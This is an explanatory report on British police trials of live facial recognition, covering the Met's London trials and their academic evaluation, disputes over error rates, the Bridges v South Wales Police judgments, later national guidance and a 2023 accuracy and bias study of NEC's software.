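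The Met treated public consent as important. It put up signs that, unlike many CCTV signs, people could usually read before coming within range of the cameras. But the information explained when and where the trial was taking place more clearly than why, or whom the police were looking for. Passers-by had a few moments to take this in and decide whether to consent. Fussey and Murray doubted that this amounted to informed consent, and pointed out that reassuring the public is different from helping an individual make a choice.

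#### The legal warning

Fussey and Murray concluded that it was "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, partly because the legal basis was unclear. The Met's documents cited six sources of law, but Fussey and Murray thought that only the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 could authorise the cameras even implicitly. Both were vague about this, and the Met had not published guidance clear enough for people to foresee how it would use the cameras.

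The other reason was necessity. The academics saw no Met document that properly considered less intrusive ways to find the same people, or that set out how serious an offence had to be. Without such a document, nobody could weigh a deployment's benefits against its intrusion. They cited a 2008 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights said that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a "special responsibility for striking the right balance".

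They limited these conclusions to the ten trials, not police facial recognition in general. They wanted national leadership on whether and how police should run such trials, and called for live trials to stop until their concerns were addressed.

In September 2019 the High Court held, in the South Wales case, that the common law gave the police "amply sufficient" powers. By the time the Met adopted live facial recognition in January 2020, two academics had warned that its trials might be unlawful, but the only British court to have ruled on the subject had sided with the police. The Court of Appeal did not hear the challenge to that ruling until June 2020.

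### Why both 81% and 0.1% were right

Most of the press coverage was about the finding that 34 of the 42 alerts, or 81%, were not verifiably correct. The Met replied that the error rate was 0.1%, which it calculated by dividing the errors by all the faces the system had processed.

The academics' report does not put the two figures side by side, but it is possible to work out roughly how they fit together. If the Met counted the same 34 alerts as errors, a rate of 0.1% implies that the cameras processed about 34,000 faces. Allowing for rounding, the number could be anywhere from about 23,000 to 68,000. Using 34,000:

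| What is being measured | Errors | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts not verified as correct | 34 | 42 alerts | 81% |
| Alerts known or judged to be wrong | 30 | 42 alerts | 71% |
| Wrong people among those stopped | 14 | 22 stops | 64% |
| Unverified alerts per face processed | 34 | About 34,000 faces | 0.1% |
| Wrong stops per face processed | 14 | About 34,000 faces | 0.04% |

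The 81% is the least favourable reasonable figure for alerts. It counts the four people lost in the crowd as errors, although some may have been the people the police wanted. It also relies on the officers' judgement that the 16 alerts they rejected were wrong. Fussey and Murray later criticised measures that depend on operators' decisions, because an operator can mistakenly reject a correct alert, and that criticism applies to part of their own figure.

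Officers wrongly stopped 14 people, not 34, but press reports made the results sound worse. Alongside the 81% figure, Thompson wrote that the system regularly misidentified people "who were then wrongly stopped".

The Met's 0.1% error rate was high for a crowd with so few wanted people in it. The system found eight of them among some 34,000 faces. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could have made only eight errors, or about one per 4,250 faces, which is less than a quarter of the rate the Met was defending.

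The 64% seems the most useful of these numbers for deciding whether officers should act on an alert. It covers the cases in which officers did act on one, and an identity check settled each case. Both sides also agree on this number, as the Met's own report shows.

### The Met's report with the National Physical Laboratory

The Met commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to evaluate the trials and published the results jointly with it. *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025) summarises the evaluation's main findings. Each trial had particular technical objectives. Among other things, the Met deliberately tested the length of the watchlist, which grew from around 250 people to more than 2,000. Most of the nine arrests came after it had grown. The report concluded that live facial recognition was a valuable policing tool.

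A longer list should produce more arrests, because more passers-by will be on it, but also more false alerts. The Met had also changed other conditions, so the trials can't show how many of the extra arrests came from the longer lists.

By the Met's count, 17 of the 27 people whom officers engaged over the ten trials (63%) were the wrong person. The Essex academics found nearly the same rate, 64%, over six trials. The two reports therefore agree closely on this measure, although they were said to contradict each other.

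The Met's results led to widespread claims that the technology was "70% effective", including in the press on the day the force announced permanent use. According to Fussey and Murray, this figure came from volunteers whom the police sent past the cameras. It measures how often the system detected volunteers, not suspects, and gives little indication that most of the people stopped had been misidentified.

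In the same month, Home Office minister Baroness Williams told the House of Lords that a passer-by had a one in 4,500 chance of triggering a false alert. At that rate, 34,000 faces would have produced about eight false alerts. The Essex academics had recorded at least 30 known or judged errors, so the minister's figure must be based on other conditions or another way of counting.

In January 2020, the case for adoption was based on trials that had produced nine arrests. The Met and South Wales Police later ran a fuller set of laboratory tests, which they announced in *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

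### What the reviews changed

The Cardiff academics had a clear effect on the equipment but much less on the rules. The supplier replaced its algorithm after their interim report, and the force improved its photographs. The academics also asked for a written watchlist policy in 2018, but the Court of Appeal was still criticising the discretion officers had over watchlists in 2020.

The ethics panel got the Met to publish more information, and was probably also the reason a legal document was written. Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs in 2019 that the Met's trials had begun in a "slightly haphazard" way and improved once it brought in outsiders. The Met also tightened its watchlist criteria from December 2018, while the Essex academics were observing, though they do not claim to have caused the change.

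There is little sign that the Met changed anything because of the finished Essex report. The force had declined its right of reply to a draft. When the academics published the report in July 2019, Duncan Ball, a senior Met officer, complained about its "negative and unbalanced tone" and called the deployments successful. He also preferred another error rate, but Thompson does not report that he identified any factual mistakes. Less than seven months later, the Met announced that it would use the technology permanently to tackle serious crime and protect vulnerable people, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police deploy NEC facial biometrics across London*.

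The police were most willing to accept advice that made the system work better or made it easier to explain. They could ignore advice that would have delayed or limited its use, and the Essex academics had no way to make them respond.

### Does a powerless review help the police?

A more serious objection is that a review with no power over a decision may do harm by making the decision look properly supervised. A police force can let academics into its control room, cite their presence as evidence of scrutiny, and then do what it had already planned.

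The Met's description of its oversight offers some support for this. Its website said that three regulators monitored and regulated its use of facial recognition. The Biometrics Commissioner's office told Fussey and Murray that doing so was outside its legal remit. Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that his code of practice carried no powers of sanction. In their later essay, Fussey and Murray concluded that none of the relevant regulators had explicit authority to limit deployments, though a Londoner reading the website would reasonably have believed that they did.

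The Essex study doesn't fit well with the objection that any outside review gives the police cover. The Met attacked the academics instead of advertising their study, and the success figure that circulated at adoption came from the evaluation the Met had commissioned and co-written. This suggests the danger is that a force can choose among several reviews. A critical review gives it little legitimacy, but a friendlier one is usually available, and most people won't compare how the two counted errors.

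Porter also thought the trials had damaged trust despite the presence of evaluators, because even he had never been clear about the trials' scope.

The best argument for the evaluators is that they published facts that only the police had. Without the Essex academics, the public would have had the Met's 0.1% figure but no independent account of the 14 wrong stops out of 22. It would also have known very little about officers overruling each other in favour of a stop, or about the date of the Met's legal document. Liberty, which was backing the South Wales case, immediately used the findings to call for an end to police use of the technology. Yeung and Li still relied on both university evaluations in 2025.

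The link to the courts is weaker. The South Wales case was first heard in May 2019, before the Essex report came out. The Cardiff report was already available and had identified loose rules for watchlists and the lack of any test for racial bias, two problems the Court of Appeal later took up. That overlap doesn't prove the judges relied on the academics, since the claimant's lawyers could have found the same gaps in the force's own documents. But South Wales Police had a written warning on both points almost two years before it lost.

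If the evaluators had been able to stop the trials, those warnings might have had more effect, but the evaluators could also have lost their access. The Met let Fussey and Murray in voluntarily, and it might have been less open with people who could shut the trial down. The Berlin trial suggests a way to avoid this problem, because the data protection commissioner set conditions before it began, so the people measuring the results did not also have to give permission. The London trials did not need permission from anyone outside the Met.

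## The South Wales case, 2018 to 2020

In October 2018, while South Wales Police was still running its trials, Edward Bridges took the force to court. Lawyers in the case told the judges that no court anywhere had considered live facial recognition. Bridges lost in the High Court in September 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal on 11 August 2020. The two courts read much the same documents but disagreed, mainly about how much the law requires of a police force that is trying something new.

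### Two days in Cardiff

Bridges complained about two deployments. In the first, on 21 December 2017, the police parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran the cameras from 8 am to 4 pm. Their watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The total of 919 was above the range of 400 to 800 that both courts gave for the force. Eight of the system's ten alerts were correct, and these led to two arrests. Officers took no action on one of the two false alerts, which implies that they approached the wrong person after the other.

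On 27 March 2018 the police pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena, where Bridges was protesting. People at earlier protests had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The watchlists included 514 people, six of whom the police had arrested at the event the year before. The only alert correctly identified one of those six, a woman with a conviction for a false bomb report. The police told the officer in charge of the event and did nothing more.

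Bridges said he had come within 6 to 10 feet of the van in Queen Street without seeing any sign about the cameras. Nobody could check whether the cameras had scanned him, because the software deletes unmatched faces immediately and the police delete the video after 31 days. The force accepted that he had been scanned so that the judges could get to the legal questions. In the High Court judgment, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) said they would have let Bridges sue even without this concession, because he had been close enough to the cameras. If people had to prove they were scanned, the deletion of data that protects their privacy would also prevent them from suing.

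Bridges filed his claim more than six months after the second deployment, and the normal limit is three months. But he was also challenging the force's continuing use of the cameras, and the force agreed that the case could go ahead. He first argued that the cameras interfered with freedom of expression and assembly as well as privacy. He later dropped the arguments about expression and assembly, so neither court decided how scanning a protest affects those freedoms.

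### The High Court accepts the trial

The force first argued that the scans did not interfere with anyone's private life. It said that people in a public street can expect cameras to film them, and that the software kept their data only for a moment. Haddon-Cave and Swift disagreed. They compared facial data to fingerprints, which are also visible to anyone who looks but can identify a person precisely. They also held that the software processes sensitive personal data about every passer-by, not just people on the watchlist, because it has to single out both the passer-by's face and the watchlist face to compare them. By the time of the appeal, everyone in the case accepted that the data was sensitive.

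The force won on almost everything else. The two judges held that the Supreme Court's 2015 remark about "intrusive methods" referred to physical intrusion, such as entering a home. They considered the cameras no more intrusive than CCTV. Bridges's lawyers did not dispute the police's basic power again on appeal.

The harder question was whether enough rules governed that power. Bridges wanted the law to specify when and where the police could use the cameras, and to limit watchlists to serious criminals at large. The Information Commissioner, who also took part in the case, wanted the law to list the categories of people the police could search for. She also wanted each use of the cameras and each addition to a watchlist to be independently authorised in advance.

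Haddon-Cave and Swift thought the existing rules were enough, because data protection law, a national code of practice on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together let people foresee how the police would use the technology. They said that requirements for independent authorisation came from cases about secret surveillance, and these cameras were not secret.

The judges also made allowances for the trial. They said that the force's policies were not final and would probably improve, but that the likelihood of improvement was "not evidence of present deficiency". This is partly fair, since an organisation should not be worse off for planning to revise its rules. But the same reasoning could also excuse loose rules at the stage when the police know least about their software.

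The judges then found both deployments proportionate. The police had used the cameras openly, for a few hours in a small area, and had arrested nobody by mistake. Over the whole police trial, the technology had led to arrests or other outcomes in 37 cases where officers had been unable to find the person by existing methods.

The judges also cited the Cardiff University evaluation, which initially helped the police in court despite its warnings. The judges quoted its conclusion that the technology could help police identify people they would otherwise have missed, and noted that the evaluators had called some results "impressive". The judges mentioned "challenges" in general terms, but not the evaluators' advice to write a watchlist policy or their inability to test for ethnic differences.

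The judges' view that the deployments were well targeted is less convincing. They recorded elsewhere in the judgment that the police generally chose locations where they could scan the most faces, and could list a suspect without any particular reason to expect that person there. The judges noted in support of their view that most people on the lists were wanted locally, and that the system found at least one of them at most events. But with hundreds of local suspects on a list and tens of thousands of people in a crowd, the police would probably find someone almost anywhere.

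| Ground of appeal | High Court, September 2019 | Court of Appeal, August 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. In accordance with the law | Yes, the existing rules were enough | No, officers had too much discretion |
| 2. Proportionality | Proportionate | Proportionate |
| 3. Impact assessment | Adequate | Inadequate |
| 4. Policy document on sensitive data | Left open | Right to leave it open |
| 5. Equality duty | Fulfilled | Breached |

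### Who could be on a watchlist, and where the cameras could go

Three senior judges heard the appeal in June 2020 and decided it unanimously. In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), they rejected the idea that a police trial of new technology deserves special treatment. An interference with private life is either in accordance with the law or it is not, even during a trial. They found it "a little curious" that the High Court had talked of reconsidering the point in future.

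They accepted that more intrusive methods need more precise rules, and placed live facial recognition between the police practices in two earlier cases. In one, the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of people whom no court had convicted, and in the other, notes about a man who attended protests. Live facial recognition was more serious than ordinary photography because it was new and automatic, used sensitive data, and covered large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

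The judges then checked whether the rules answered two questions, which the lawyers called the "who question" and the "where question". Data protection law required little more than a proper policing purpose and a need to use the data. Under the national code, operators were supposed to have a clear policy on whom to include, but neither the code nor its official guidance set out what the policy should contain.

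The force's own documents did not settle who could be put on a watchlist. One assessment listed suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The Court of Appeal considered the first three categories objective, but thought that the fourth could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later assessment left out the fourth category, so the documents were also inconsistent. The force's operating procedure required officers to record why they had included each person, but did not limit whom they could include.

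The force's barrister could not point to any rule on where the cameras could be used. One document described the kinds of events at which the police had already used them, but the judges pointed out that it put no limit on future deployments. A senior officer normally made the decision but had no criteria to apply. The judges said one possible criterion was whether the police had reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the location.

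The ruling did not require short watchlists. Suspicion of any offence, however minor, seems to count as an objective category, so the list of 536 suspects used in Queen Street would probably have passed this part of the test. The judges declined to write a policy for the police and left open whether the rules should be local or national.

The judges did not require prior approval either. The Information Commissioner relied on a European Union judgment that called for advance review by a court or independent body when states order phone companies to keep customers' records. The Court of Appeal found that case different, partly because it concerned covert surveillance and specific rules of EU law.

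Bridges's lawyers also argued that examining proportionality in court after the event was not enough, because people may never find out that the police have scanned them. The judges replied that the force had done all it reasonably could to tell the public, through social media, leaflets and large signs about 100 metres from the cameras. That answers the argument only for people who noticed the publicity, and the same judges accepted that many people probably did not know about the scanning. An inspector had also told the High Court that the force might not disclose the details of a deployment if it wanted someone to turn up and be caught.

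### Why the impact assessment failed

Once the first ground succeeded, the impact assessment was almost bound to fail. The force had written it assuming that the cameras would not breach the right to private life. The Court of Appeal had just decided that they did, so the force could not have properly assessed the risks or planned how to deal with them.

The judges thought some of the criticisms of the document were unfair. The force had recognised that people might find the cameras intrusive, discussed the right to privacy and stated openly that it wanted to process as many people as possible. Other criticisms fell outside the ground of appeal, including that the force had ignored racial bias and the risk of officers stopping an innocent person after a false alert. The court therefore did not decide how thoroughly an impact assessment must deal with those risks.

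This makes impact assessments look fairly weak as a safeguard. An organisation that misunderstands the law will repeat the mistake in its assessment, and may not find out until it loses in court. The High Court had been willing to accept any "conscientious assessment" without second-guessing it, and the force passed that test.

The remaining data protection ground concerned a separate document, in which police must explain how they will protect sensitive data and when they will delete it. The High Court had doubted that the force's version was detailed enough but had not decided the point, and the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to leave it undecided. Both deployments Bridges challenged took place before the requirement came into force, and the Information Commissioner had considered the document just about sufficient. She published guidance in November 2019, after the High Court's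 judgment, and the force revised the document in response.

### The bias nobody had checked

Bridges claimed that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The force had written an equality assessment in April 2017, before the first deployment, and never produced another. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in his complaint, since nobody had firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, because the equality duty is meant to make public bodies look for such evidence.

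The force argued that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that the duty concerns what a public body finds out before it makes a decision, and that a later check by an officer is no substitute. People also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. In the earlier London trials, the Essex academics had watched officers act on 14 false alerts.

The force also relied on figures from Dominic Edgell, a police constable who had reviewed the alerts from the period between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018:

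| Alerts for | Total | Correct | False | Share that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Everyone | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Edgell attributed many of the false alerts for women to two women on the watchlists whose faces had unusually generic features. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out bias, because if the software were worse at telling women apart, more women's faces would seem generic.

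He also found that 98.5% of the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European", which left only three for everyone else. Whether that was more or less than their share depends on the makeup of the crowd. If everyone else made up 0.5% of the crowd, they received three times their share, but if they made up 10%, they received much less than their share. Edgell could not know the makeup of the crowd, because the software had deleted the faces that did not trigger an alert. The judges accepted that the force could not recover this information, but said it still needed to test the software for bias.

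#### Commercial secrecy

The most direct evidence about the software came from Paul Roberts, who worked for a subsidiary of NEC, the software's manufacturer. He said the company had trained it on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. But he would not give the exact composition of the training data, which he described as commercially sensitive.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence for Bridges. He explained that unbalanced training images can make a system less accurate for some groups, and that common facial recognition systems have shown this bias. He could not tell whether this system was biased without NEC's data, and he thought the police could not tell either.

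Bridges could not produce evidence about the particular software while NEC kept its data secret, and the High Court treated this lack of evidence as a reason the force had not needed to investigate further. The Court of Appeal reversed this. It accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but held that the force could not delegate its equality duty and still had to satisfy itself about bias. It also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges had sued.

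This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for other new technologies, because it prevents a public body from using its supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not knowing. But the judges may have attached too much importance to the training data. Jain had also described a test that would compare the software's scores for men and women, including scores that triggered no alert. That test requires access to the software and a suitable set of faces, but not to NEC's training images. The Cardiff evaluators lacked the money to test for ethnic differences, although the force had sought £1.95 million for the project. Low priority seems to have hindered testing at least as much as secrecy did.

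#### Whether a trial lowers the standard

The High Court had said that the force was meeting the equality duty as a trial required, by reviewing its deployments as it went along. The Court of Appeal held that the duty is the same in a trial as at any other time and that, if anything, gathering information is more important before or during a trial.

The scope of that last remark is uncertain. In October 2025 the Court of Appeal said in *The King (DM) v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* that it was "not entirely clear" what point the High Court had been making, and therefore how to understand the reply. The finding against South Wales Police doesn't depend on the remark, because the force had failed to make reasonable enquiries, which were required whether or not trials call for extra care.

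### Why the number of people scanned did not count

The Court of Appeal did not strictly need to consider proportionality once it had decided that the use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law, but it did so because it had heard full argument on the point. Bridges's lawyers no longer argued that the police could have used a less intrusive method, so the dispute was about whether the benefits outweighed the intrusion.

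They wanted the judges to count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges refused for two reasons. One was that Bridges had complained about the use of the cameras against him on particular days. If he had challenged a general policy, it might have been appropriate to consider everyone it affected.

The judges also said that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges. They said that weighing the impact was "not a question of simple multiplication", so a very slight impact does not become weightier because it affects many people.

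This argument has some merit. Human rights belong to individuals, and a court that added up every tiny intrusion might have to rule against ordinary CCTV too. Half a million momentary scans may also be less serious than one night of wrongful detention.

But under the first ground, the judges had treated the number of people scanned as a reason to require clearer rules, so it is odd that they gave it no weight here. Some possible harms, such as losing the ability to walk through a city anonymously or fewer people attending protests, only appear when the police scan a lot of people. A claim about two days in Cardiff was a poor way to test for these harms.

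The case also did not involve the people most directly affected by mistakes, those stopped because of a false alert. This had never happened to Bridges, so the judges did not have to decide how serious it would be.

### What the ruling left lawful

The Court of Appeal declared that the force's use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law and that the force had breached the equality duty, both on the two dates and on an ongoing basis. The declaration also covered the impact assessment, but only for the force's ongoing use, since the Data Protection Act 2018 was not yet in force on either date. Bridges had originally asked for damages as well, but both sides eventually agreed that a declaration was enough. They disagreed about its wording, and the judges chose the force's version. The judges did not order the police to stop using the cameras. The force told the court that it would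 not appeal.

The ruling left the police considerable freedom. They could still use live facial recognition under the common law, without an Act of Parliament or permission from an outside body. They could search for people suspected of minor offences, and they could write the necessary rules themselves as long as they published them.

The judges called the automatic and almost immediate deletion of unmatched faces "crucial" and wanted the rules to require it. This limit may matter more in future than it did at the time, because a system that kept those faces would need a new legal justification.

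Bridges's lawyers asked the Court of Appeal to consider what would happen if the police connected the software to Britain's wider CCTV network and tracked people around the country. They quoted Lord Kerr, who had said in a Supreme Court dissent that a power's legality depends on its "potential reach", even if the police use it with restraint. The court refused to consider hypothetical uses and said that courts could deal with them if they arose. Judges normally work this way, which stops them from ruling on technology that may never exist. It also means that they would probably not assess nationwide tracking until the police had at least begun to build it.

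### Three years and two months

The High Court gave 31 May 2017 as the date of the deployment that led to the first arrest, though elsewhere it put the first use in June. Counting from 31 May, the police had been using the cameras for more than three years when the final ruling came:

| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First deployment | 31 May 2017 | |
| Bridges files his claim | 3 October 2018 | 16 months |
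| High Court judgment | 4 September 2019 | 11 months |
| Court of Appeal judgment | 11 August 2020 | 11 months |

The court case took up 22 of the 38 months between the first deployment and the final ruling. Even if Bridges had sued on the day of the first deployment, a case of the same length would not have ended until spring 2019.

The force had carried out most of its trials before any judge heard the case. It had used the cameras about 50 times by April 2019. Yeung and Li counted 69 deployments over the whole trial, which suggests that about 19 more took place while the courts were considering the claim. The cameras scanned about 21,500 faces at one rugby international and 44,500 over a weekend in Swansea.

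The first judgment made the delay worse. It stood for 11 months, during which the Met announced permanent use.

#### The claim against the Met

An earlier case began on 24 July 2018, when Big Brother Watch and Jenny Jones, a member of the House of Lords, asked the High Court for permission to challenge the Met and the Home Secretary. Their solicitors, Leigh Day, announced this in *Big Brother Watch and Baroness Jenny Jones begin landmark legal challenge* (2018). They crowdfunded the case. Their lawyers had already written to the Met and the Home Secretary, arguing that the cameras breached the rights to privacy, expression and assembly and that no statute or code regulated them, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian" facial recognition cameras*.

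*Facial recognition technology hit by legal challenge* (Dearden, 2018) reported that the claim came just before a new trial of the technology in Stratford. Biometric Update's *Big Brother Watch takes UK police to court* reported that the Met said it had committed to ten trials. The Met went ahead and held the remaining five over the next seven months.

It is unclear how the London claim ended. It had evidently not led to a ruling on live facial recognition by May 2019, when lawyers in the South Wales case said that no court had considered the technology. The Met had finished its trials three months earlier. The London claimants sued about as early as anyone could have hoped, when the Met was only halfway through, but still didn't get a decision in time to affect the trials.

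### An early test or a late one?

The lawyers and judges in the South Wales case saw it as an early test. The judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, wrote that the parties wanted guidance while the technology was still being trialled and before police forces adopted it nationally. South Wales Police cooperated by accepting that its cameras had scanned Bridges and agreeing that the case could proceed.

The Court of Appeal also ruled before anyone had proved serious harm. It found the force in breach although Bridges had suffered very little and nobody had shown that the software was biased. A system that required proof of serious harm would not have found a breach. The judges said they hoped that every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to check for racial and gender bias.

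A less cooperative defendant might have slowed the case considerably by disputing whether the cameras had scanned Bridges, opposing permission for judicial review or appealing to the Supreme Court. The 22 months in court are therefore closer to a good result than a typical one.

The case largely failed to restrain the South Wales trial. The claim that it came before national use is also weaker than it looks, since London's Metropolitan Police had already adopted the technology permanently. Two of the three breaches could be fixed mainly by rewriting documents. In 2026 the High Court decided that the Met's later policy was clear enough, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

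Better documents can still be useful. If a policy limits whom the police may search for and where, someone can hold them to it. It would have been difficult to show that an officer had broken the rules South Wales Police had in 2018. The equality ruling goes further, because it requires a force to get evidence about its software rather than just describe it more carefully.

The judges found most of the problems by reading documents. They could see that the force had no rule about locations and had not tested for bias, and they did not need to know how many people the police had arrested or what had happened in Queen Street. An outside body with the power to refuse permission could have found the same gaps before the first deployment, but it might also have missed them, as two experienced High Court judges did after a three-day hearing.

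## What the police changed after the judgment, 2020 to 2024

South Wales Police stopped scanning the public after it lost in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, although the judges had not ordered it to stop. After 19 months without any deployments, it returned to Cardiff city centre on 19 March 2022 with more trials, this time to check the system for bias (Jacques, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, 2022). Routine use resumed in April 2023, almost 32 months after the judgment (ITV News, *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023).

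The force said the judgment left a "small number of policy areas" to resolve, and did not treat it as a ruling against the technology itself. Mark Travis, one of its senior officers, said that nothing in the judgment "fundamentally undermined" police use of facial recognition. The force also gave up less by stopping than it would have in a normal year, because the pandemic had closed the stadiums where it used the cameras most.

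It is harder to show that the judgment caused the gap in London deployments. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* says that forces paused live deployments for nearly two years after the ruling. But the Met was not a party to the case, and Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, attributes the lack of Met deployments in 2021 to the pandemic. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the cameras, so she has no obvious reason to play down the ruling's effect.

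The dates support her. The Met used live facial recognition at Oxford Circus on 28 January 2022, the day after the government relaxed its mask rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*. National guidance came two months later, and the study of racial bias more than a year later. If the Met had been waiting to satisfy the judges, it would probably have waited for at least one of these.

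### New rules for the old gaps

The government amended the national code on surveillance cameras in August 2021 to adopt parts of the judgment, according to South Wales Police's account in Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. The force also revised its own policies. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on 22 March 2022, three days after the force restarted its trials.

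| What the Court of Appeal found | What changed | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers could put almost anyone on a watchlist | The College listed permitted categories | Suspicion of any offence is enough |
| No rule limited where the cameras could go | The College listed sensitive places and required advance notice | No place on the list is off limits |
| The force wrote its impact assessment on a wrong view of the law | Forces revised their documents | Each force still assesses itself |
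| The force had not checked for bias | The National Physical Laboratory tested the software | The result depends on the threshold |

The rules on watchlists changed most. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), a senior officer must approve the criteria for each list, and the list must fit a particular operation or policing aim. Staff must load it no more than 24 hours before the cameras start, so it is up to date. They must also record whether it includes anyone under 18, anyone under 13 or anyone with a disability that might affect recognition. Young children are harder for such systems to recognise and easier to confuse with each other.

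The permitted categories are people wanted by the courts, suspects, people breaking a bail condition or court order by being there, missing people at increased risk, and people who might cause harm, including financial harm, to themselves or others. A final category covers victims, possible witnesses and close associates of wanted people. The College says forces should use this category only by exception and with written reasons. One of its examples is a knife attack in which CCTV shows the faces of bystanders but not the attackers, so the police search for the bystanders.

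This final category covers many of the same people as the catch-all one that the judges had rejected in South Wales, but the guidance specifies who they are and what an officer must show before adding them. That probably answers the judges' objection, but not the broader objection that the police should not scan a crowd for witnesses at all. Fraser Sampson, in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing*, welcomed the guidance but objected to scanning for witnesses.

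The rules on locations are looser. The College of Policing's *Where* (2022) lists places where people may expect more privacy, including hospitals, places of worship, schools, polling stations and demonstrations. The officer in charge may still use the cameras there, but must first consider whether the police need that particular site and whether they could achieve the same thing elsewhere. Forces should normally announce deployments in advance, and put up signs early enough for people to avoid the cameras.

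Chief officers also set up their own oversight, with some involvement from the elected police commissioner and, where possible, people who don't run the deployments. This is more oversight than South Wales Police had in 2017, but nobody outside the force has to give permission for a deployment.

The College told forces that their impact assessments must comply with the Data Protection Act, as the law already required. South Wales Police continued to have problems with its paperwork. In August 2025, the data protection regulator, the ICO, told the force to make its records of how long it kept data accurate and consistent, according to its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025).

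### The Met keeps its policy until 2024

The Met had written its main policy for the launch of permanent use in January 2020, before the Court of Appeal ruled. In the judgment on a later challenge, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe this "initial policy framework" as governing the cameras until September 2024, though the Met may have amended parts of it before then. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Equality Impact Assessment*, police priorities and intelligence determine the place and purpose of a deployment, which then determine who goes on the watchlist.

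On 14 March 2024 the Met decided to review the policy. In June, after two claimants had sued, it accepted that parts were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. It replaced the whole framework on 11 September 2024 with a policy that allows three specific kinds of deployment. The Met took four years to produce the clear limits on location that the Court of Appeal had found missing in South Wales, and the lawsuit against it was still under way when it did so.

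### The 2023 accuracy study

The equality ruling led the police to have the technology tested, as well as to write new documents. The Home Office gave the Met money for testing in August 2021, and the Met and South Wales Police hired the National Physical Laboratory to do it at the end of that year. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

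Mansfield tested version 4 of NEC's NeoFace, the software both forces were using. He recruited 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for film extras. The under-18s were police cadets. The volunteers included 111 black, 98 Asian and 170 white people. In July and August 2022 they walked past police cameras at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff, scanning a barcode each time so that the researchers knew when they had passed.

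The police were searching for real suspects at the time, but the volunteers were not on their watchlist. The researchers saved the video and later ran it against their own lists, so a false match in the study could not lead to anyone being stopped. One list contained the volunteers, to measure how often the system detected them. Another contained about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, to measure how often it mistook a volunteer for one of them.

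Longer lists produce more false alerts, so Mansfield used one almost 20 times longer than any the police had used, in order to get enough errors to study, and then scaled the result down. At a threshold of 0.60, the system falsely matched 0.30% of walks. For a watchlist of 10,000, the estimate is

$$0.30\% \times \frac{10{,}000}{178{,}000} \approx 0.017\%,$$

or about 1 in 6,000 passers-by. For a list of 1,000, which is more typical of South Wales, it is about 1 in 60,000. The same software at the same threshold would therefore produce ten times as many false alerts per passer-by in London as in Cardiff.

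| Threshold | Volunteers detected | Expected false alerts, list of 10,000 | Women / men falsely matched | Asian / black / white volunteers falsely matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | About 1 in 25,000 or fewer | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 1 in 7,000 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 1 in 6,000 | 2 / 5 | 4 / 3 / 0 |
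| 0.58 | 88% | 1 in 3,700 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1 in 1,500 | 16 / 17 | 8 / 22 / 3 |

The last two columns count people matched against the full list of 178,000. The fourth row uses settings that accept more blurred or angled faces, which produced the headline detection rate of 89%. Mansfield gave the earlier software's detection rate as 72%, with 1 false alert in 1,000, so NEC's product had improved a great deal.

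#### Why the threshold decides the result

In this test, the highest similarity scores between two different people came mostly from black volunteers. A threshold of 0.64 was above all of these scores, so nobody had a false match and there was no difference between groups to measure. At a threshold of 0.56, many of these scores were high enough to count as matches, and the system falsely matched about 20% of the black volunteers, 8% of the Asian volunteers and 2% of the white volunteers.

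The software is therefore not equally accurate for every group, but a high threshold mostly prevents the difference from affecting anybody. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. He counted a system as equitable if the results were the same for every group, or if any difference was statistically insignificant or too small to matter in practice.

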